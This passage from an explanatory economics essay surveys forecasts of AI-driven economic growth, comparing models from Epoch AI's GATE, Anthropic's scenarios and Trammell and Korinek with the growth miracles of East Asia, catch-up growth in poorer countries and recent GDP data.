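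Clancy objected that past automation should have had similar effects, but the growth rate hadn't changed. Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each replaced a small part of the work and required costly changes around them, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. Epoch AI, the research group where he worked, later found that growth sped up more easily in its own model than the group had expected.

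### How fast capital can build more capital

Even with workers replaced, someone has to build the machines. Each year an economy adds investment to its capital and loses some to wear. If output rises in step with capital, as it could once machines no longer need workers, then

g = s × (Y/K) − δ

where g is the growth rate, s the share of output saved and invested, Y/K output per unit of capital, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. Davidson uses the same relationship as an upper limit on growth when technology stands still.

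The following figures are an illustration, with 5% of capital wearing out each year. Capital here includes the AI systems themselves.

| Capital, as a multiple of yearly output | Growth if the economy saves 20% | Growth if it saves 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 1.5 | 8.3% | 21.7% |
| 1.14 | 12.5% | 30.0% |

A saving rate of 40% of output is close to the highest in the growth miracles, and capital worth three times output is a reasonable figure for an economy today. Together they give growth of about 8% a year, roughly the pace of the miracles. Unlike in the miracles, growth wouldn't fade, because there would no longer be a shortage of workers to run the extra machines. But it wouldn't be explosive either, since reaching 30% with that much capital per unit of output would require investing 105% of output.

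So explosive growth needs either capital that produces output equal to its own value much faster, or technology that keeps improving. If output per unit of capital rose 2% a year, the economy in the first row, saving 40%, would reach 30% growth after about 46 years. At 5% a year, it would take about 17 years.

Erdil and Besiroglu get 30% growth without any technological progress because they assume that AI labor is very cheap. Using 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of the computation done by a human brain, they put the cost of replacing a worker at around $15,000. At that cost, an economy that saves 20% of its output grows at 30%. If equipment wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to save 40% to grow as fast, and they cite East Asia to show that countries can save that much. Both cases require total capital to be worth only two thirds of a year's output.

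That figure leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an industrial robot at about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, their formula would require saving 83% of output. They note that robot prices could fall a long way as robots become more common. Many jobs, such as programming, need no robot. But they also give a higher estimate of the brain's computation, and under that estimate explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices even without robots. Hardware costs have been halving about every two and a half years, so their case is stronger the later such AI arrives.

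They return to China when they consider whether factories and equipment could expand that fast. China sustained growth of about 10% and reached about 15% in its best year, so they argue that 30% needs "only" a doubling of that peak. Using a single year is fair here because they count one year of GWP 30% above its previous high as explosive growth, but it wouldn't be fair under the definition in *Asterisk*, which requires a decade. They judge explosive growth about as likely as not, given nearly complete automation.

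### What a record maximum can show

Past growth rates can make faster growth improbable if the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, but no number of slower cases can show that faster growth is impossible. Pritchett and Summers found 28 episodes of growth above 6% per person. If the next episode were another draw from the same pool, its chance of being the fastest of the 29 would be 1 in 29, or about 3%. Its chance of being three times as fast as the previous record would be far smaller.

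A forecaster who expects AI to help workers without replacing them has good reason to use that pool, or the even slower growth record of frontier economies. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this for ordinary inventions, and wouldn't expect cheap fusion power, for example, to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can replace workers because labor is the one major input that investment can't currently expand.

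For that kind of AI, the closest historical cases are farming and industrialization, which each removed an earlier limit on growth. There are only two such cases, and nobody measured growth during the first. They suggest that large accelerations happen but don't show how large the next would be. Clancy and Besiroglu agreed on most of this history and on what the growth models predict under full automation. Their probabilities still differed by at least 45 percentage points, mainly because they disagreed about how long the last human tasks would take to automate.

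## 2025 and 2026: forecasts of double-digit growth at the frontier

In 2021 Davidson asked whether growth of 30% a year was plausible before 2100. Most of the forecasts debated in 2025 and 2026 were for slower growth, but sooner. Some put growth in rich countries at 10% to 15% a year, perhaps within a decade. The growth miracles sustained the lower end of that range for ten years at a time, but reached the upper end only in single years.

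### From 2% to doubling every year

Most economists' forecasts are below 7%. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years (Harford, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, 2025). The economist Gad Levanon expects American growth to average 3% to 4% through 2031 if there is no recession (EconoTimes, *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute asked several groups about growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. AI experts expected about 5% a year, while economists and people with a record of accurate forecasting expected less (Coefficient Giving, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI*, 2026).

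In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article, the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that growth may start slowly because production is limited by the essential tasks that people still do, as a chain is limited by its weakest links. Growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has taken over almost all of those tasks, but this may take decades.

The investment firm ARK Invest considers 7% growth plausible. Harford notes that countries have grown this fast while catching up, but that it would be new for the richest economies. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) also estimate long-run average growth of about 7%, with a great deal of risk around that average.

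The best-known forecast between 10% and 20% comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who said that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, trace the remark to a New York Times piece of February 12, 2026. They also quote two higher forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year and beyond in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. If he meant a doubling every year, that is 100% growth, more than Guyana reached in its best year of new oil production.

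Many of these numbers are for different periods or depend on different assumptions. Levanon's is a forecast for the next few years, while the 5% from AI experts is for 2050 and applies only if AI progresses rapidly. Most of the models behind the higher numbers assume a large amount of automation.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three futures for the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but did not assign probabilities to them. They wrote the paper for Anthropic's research institute, and Charles Jones had joined Anthropic as an employee that summer.

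| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives growth of 15% a year and a doubling time of 4.5 years for the extreme scenario. The doubling time is shorter than the 5.0 years implied by ordinary annual growth of 15% because the paper measures growth as the change in the natural logarithm of GDP. A change of 0.154 multiplies output by e^0.154, or 1.166, so ordinary annual growth is 16.6% and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.154 = 4.5 years.

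Growth of 16.6% would beat the best single year of the four main growth miracles, China's 15.2% in 1984. But that is the rate for only one year, after growth has risen steeply. GDP in this scenario rises 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, an average of about 10% a year, which is close to the growth miracles' rates in their best decades.

Almost all of the extra growth comes from AI spreading to more tasks and doing them better. By the paper's estimates, AI affected about 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires that share to rise twentyfold in three and a half years. This source of growth would run out once AI had spread to every task it could do, much as catch-up growth does. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger at the end than it would have been without AI, because research in the model still depends on physical work. The capital stock has to grow by roughly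 14% a year, compared with the 12.3% that Young measured in Taiwan.

Anthropic also published criticisms from economists who had read a draft. Some thought the extreme scenario was better seen as a thought experiment. More than one thought the model might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out advanced robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

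Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults to predict AI's abilities and use, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, and the middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 10%. Respondents did not predict GDP itself, so the growth figures depend on the model as much as on public opinion.

### What investors seem to expect

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter conclude that productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify spending on this scale. In their model, the capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so they can infer from a surge in investment how large a jump in productivity companies expect.

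Because the AI sector is still small, that jump would add only about 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years, so the total gain ranges from 5 to 58 points. For the years after 2030, they infer from stock prices that the chance of another jump is about 4% a year.

A 4% yearly chance of multiplying productivity by 2.7 adds an average of 0.04 × 1.7, or 6.8% a year, which is close to their long-run figure of 7%. But no jump would happen in 24 years out of 25, whereas Taiwan grew at the same average rate far more steadily.

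The method also assumes that the companies are right on average. If they are wrong, the estimate measures their optimism. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that the spending might then become the largest misallocation of capital in history.

### How GATE gets past the record

In Epoch AI's GATE model of the world economy, growth exceeds that of any of the growth miracles long before AI can do every job. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do about 50% to 70% of them.

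The main reason is that labor becomes an input that investment can build up. Spending on more chips, better chips and better algorithms increases the amount of work AI can do. The tasks left to people still hold output back, but only moderately. GATE's default setting for how well one task can stand in for another corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. With that value in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, unlimited machine work on 30% of tasks multiplies the effective workforce by about 2.5, as people move to the other 70%. If factories and equipment keep pace, this is enough for five years of growth at 20%. With 60% of tasks automated, the effective workforce grows tenfold, enough for almost nine years at 30%.

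So partial automation could produce a burst of very fast growth if people build the AI systems quickly enough. GATE's assumptions about that speed are much harder to accept. In the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of gross world product, about 65 times what the five American companies invested that year. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, such as companies capturing only part of the benefit of AI or investors fearing regulation, but isn't sure which matters most. Growth in the default simulation also reached 23% in 2027, which GATE's makers considered extremely unlikely.

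The model therefore adds three obstacles to growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, which Epoch AI compares to the peak rates in East Asia. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The model omits the cost of robots and the slow spread of new technology through businesses, which would both reduce growth, as well as total factor productivity growth, which would raise it.

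### Automating production and automating research

GATE's results rest on machines replacing workers. Many AI researchers put more weight on machines replacing scientists and engineers, including those who develop AI. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review they revised in September 2025, find that automating production has the more certain effect. If machines can do all the work of production, output can be written as

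Y = A × K + B × L

where A and B are the productivities of capital (K) and labor (L). As in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, output can then grow quickly even if technology stands still. If A also rises, growth accelerates.

Automating only research might speed up growth a great deal if many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel. But some limits on research may remain no matter how many researchers there are, and people would still have to make the goods.

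Trammell and Korinek address the common objection that land and natural resources would stop the expansion by considering an economy in which landowners receive a fixed 5% of income. Long-run growth is then g(A) / (1 − α), where g(A) is the growth rate of technology and α is now the share of income going to all accumulable inputs. Before automation α is 33%, and technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. After automation α is 95%, and the same technology growth gives 20%. This result requires land's share to stay at 5%. If nothing can easily replace land, its share rises as machines multiply, and growth eventually stops.

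Trammell and Korinek also argue that automation will eventually happen if it is possible at any price, because rising wages will make the machines worth buying, though this could take a long time.

### Ten times richer in fifteen years

The economists Moll and Imas are optimistic about AI's abilities but doubt that double-digit growth will follow soon. They recommend thinking about how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. People would be twice as rich after 15 years of 4.7% annual growth, and ten times as rich after 15 years of 16.6%, the rate in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Thirty years at 16.6% would make them 100 times as rich, while Taiwan's output grew sixteenfold in its best thirty years.

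They call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. For double-digit growth, they argue, five things all have to be true:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy a lot of economic value.
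- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

GDP growth depends on how people divide their spending between automated goods and everything else. Suppose output of automated goods grows 30% a year and output of everything else grows 2%. If people spend half their money on each, GDP grows by about 16%. But automated goods become cheaper, and people may spend the savings on care, housing or live performances. Once automated goods make up only a tenth of spending, GDP grows by less than 5%, even though output of those goods still grows 30% a year.

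The last condition seems too strict. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, automating production alone is enough for much faster growth, and Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches 15% with almost no contribution from research. The other four conditions are harder to dismiss, especially over 10 to 15 years.

None of the conditions comes from the record of the growth miracles. Moll and Imas even say that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth rates in single digits. They object to the timing and make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

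They think AI insiders may be extrapolating from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), Moll compares this to the 2022 gas crisis in Germany, when industry insiders made the same mistake. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests another explanation: technologists and economists may differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the beliefs they started with. Ramani and Wang's baseline of steady growth at the frontier is one such starting belief.

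Moll and Imas point to a bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. GDP per person never grew that fast in a single year in any of the four main growth miracles. The economist Arnold Kling reads the odds as four to one against 15%, according to EconoTimes. At those odds, betting on 15% makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is above 20%.

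### Catching up with a faster frontier

If AI did speed up growth at the frontier, the limits on catch-up growth would change too. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models this for Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Davidson wrote his report. In his model, firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall steadily everywhere, but poorer countries have cheaper workers and pay more to install and run machines. They automate the same tasks as the frontier, D years later:

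D = h × log₂(R)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and R is how many times more machines cost, relative to labor, in the poorer country than in the richer one. If h is three years and R is 10, the lag is ten years. For comparison, poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

In the central scenario, growth at the frontier rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years, and a typical poorer country starts at 2.5%. His formulas give these growth rates:

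| Year | Frontier growth | Poorer country's growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 18.0% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 18.0% | 12.7% |
| 25 | 18.0% | 18.5% |

By year 25 the poorer country is growing faster than any growth miracle did, but its income is only about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The growth miracles grew half as fast and still closed much of their gap with the frontier, because the frontier was growing at only about 2%.

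Latham-Proença took the 18% from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Donghyun Suh and doesn't present it as a forecast. In their calculation, the economy invests 56% of its output, more than Singapore's 47% in 1984, and is assumed to have automated every task. Automating only three quarters of the tasks that humans do now gives frontier growth of 12.1%, and automating half gives 7.7%. GATE gives around 30% when AI can do half or slightly more of all tasks, so growth also depends on assumptions about how cheaply and quickly people can add machines.

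Nothing in the model closes the gap after year 25. Earlier catch-up growth did close gaps. If a country at a tenth of frontier income also narrowed the logarithmic gap by 3% a year, it would grow at about 25% while the frontier grew at 18%. Coefficient Giving considers such convergence possible if later growth comes from ideas that poor countries can copy for free. It is less likely if growth comes from expensive machines that poor countries would have to buy.

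### Growth so far

American GDP was 2.2% higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and investment in AI accounted for about a fifth of that increase, according to Wachter and Wachter. According to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by Bloomberg, American growth is running at 2.6% for 2026, and large banks forecast between 1.9% and 2.5% for 2027, when they expect AI investment to grow more slowly. China's economy grew 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026.

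Productivity growth in the United States has picked up recently. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They find that AI has had only a small effect on productivity across the economy so far, because most firms use it lightly or not at all. Wolfers (2026) writes in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that Americans are still waiting for AI's productivity boom. Zhu estimates that total factor productivity in China has grown only about 1% a year since 2007.

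On these figures, double-digit growth hasn't begun in either country. They are also hard to reconcile with GATE's default simulation, in which the world economy is already accelerating sharply. It is too early to tell which of Anthropic's three scenarios is right, because GDP up to mid-2026 is nearly the same in all of them and most of the difference appears after 2027. Whether American growth exceeds 5% in 2029 would be a clearer test, since it peaked at 4.7% even in the boom of the late 1990s.

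GDP could also be misleading in the meantime, because building data centers in the United States raises GDP in the year of construction, whether or not the AI they run ever makes other businesses more productive. Productivity in businesses that use AI is therefore better evidence than total growth. China's growth rate is even harder to interpret, because any gain from AI coincides with a slowdown that economists expected anyway as the country's catch-up growth ran out.
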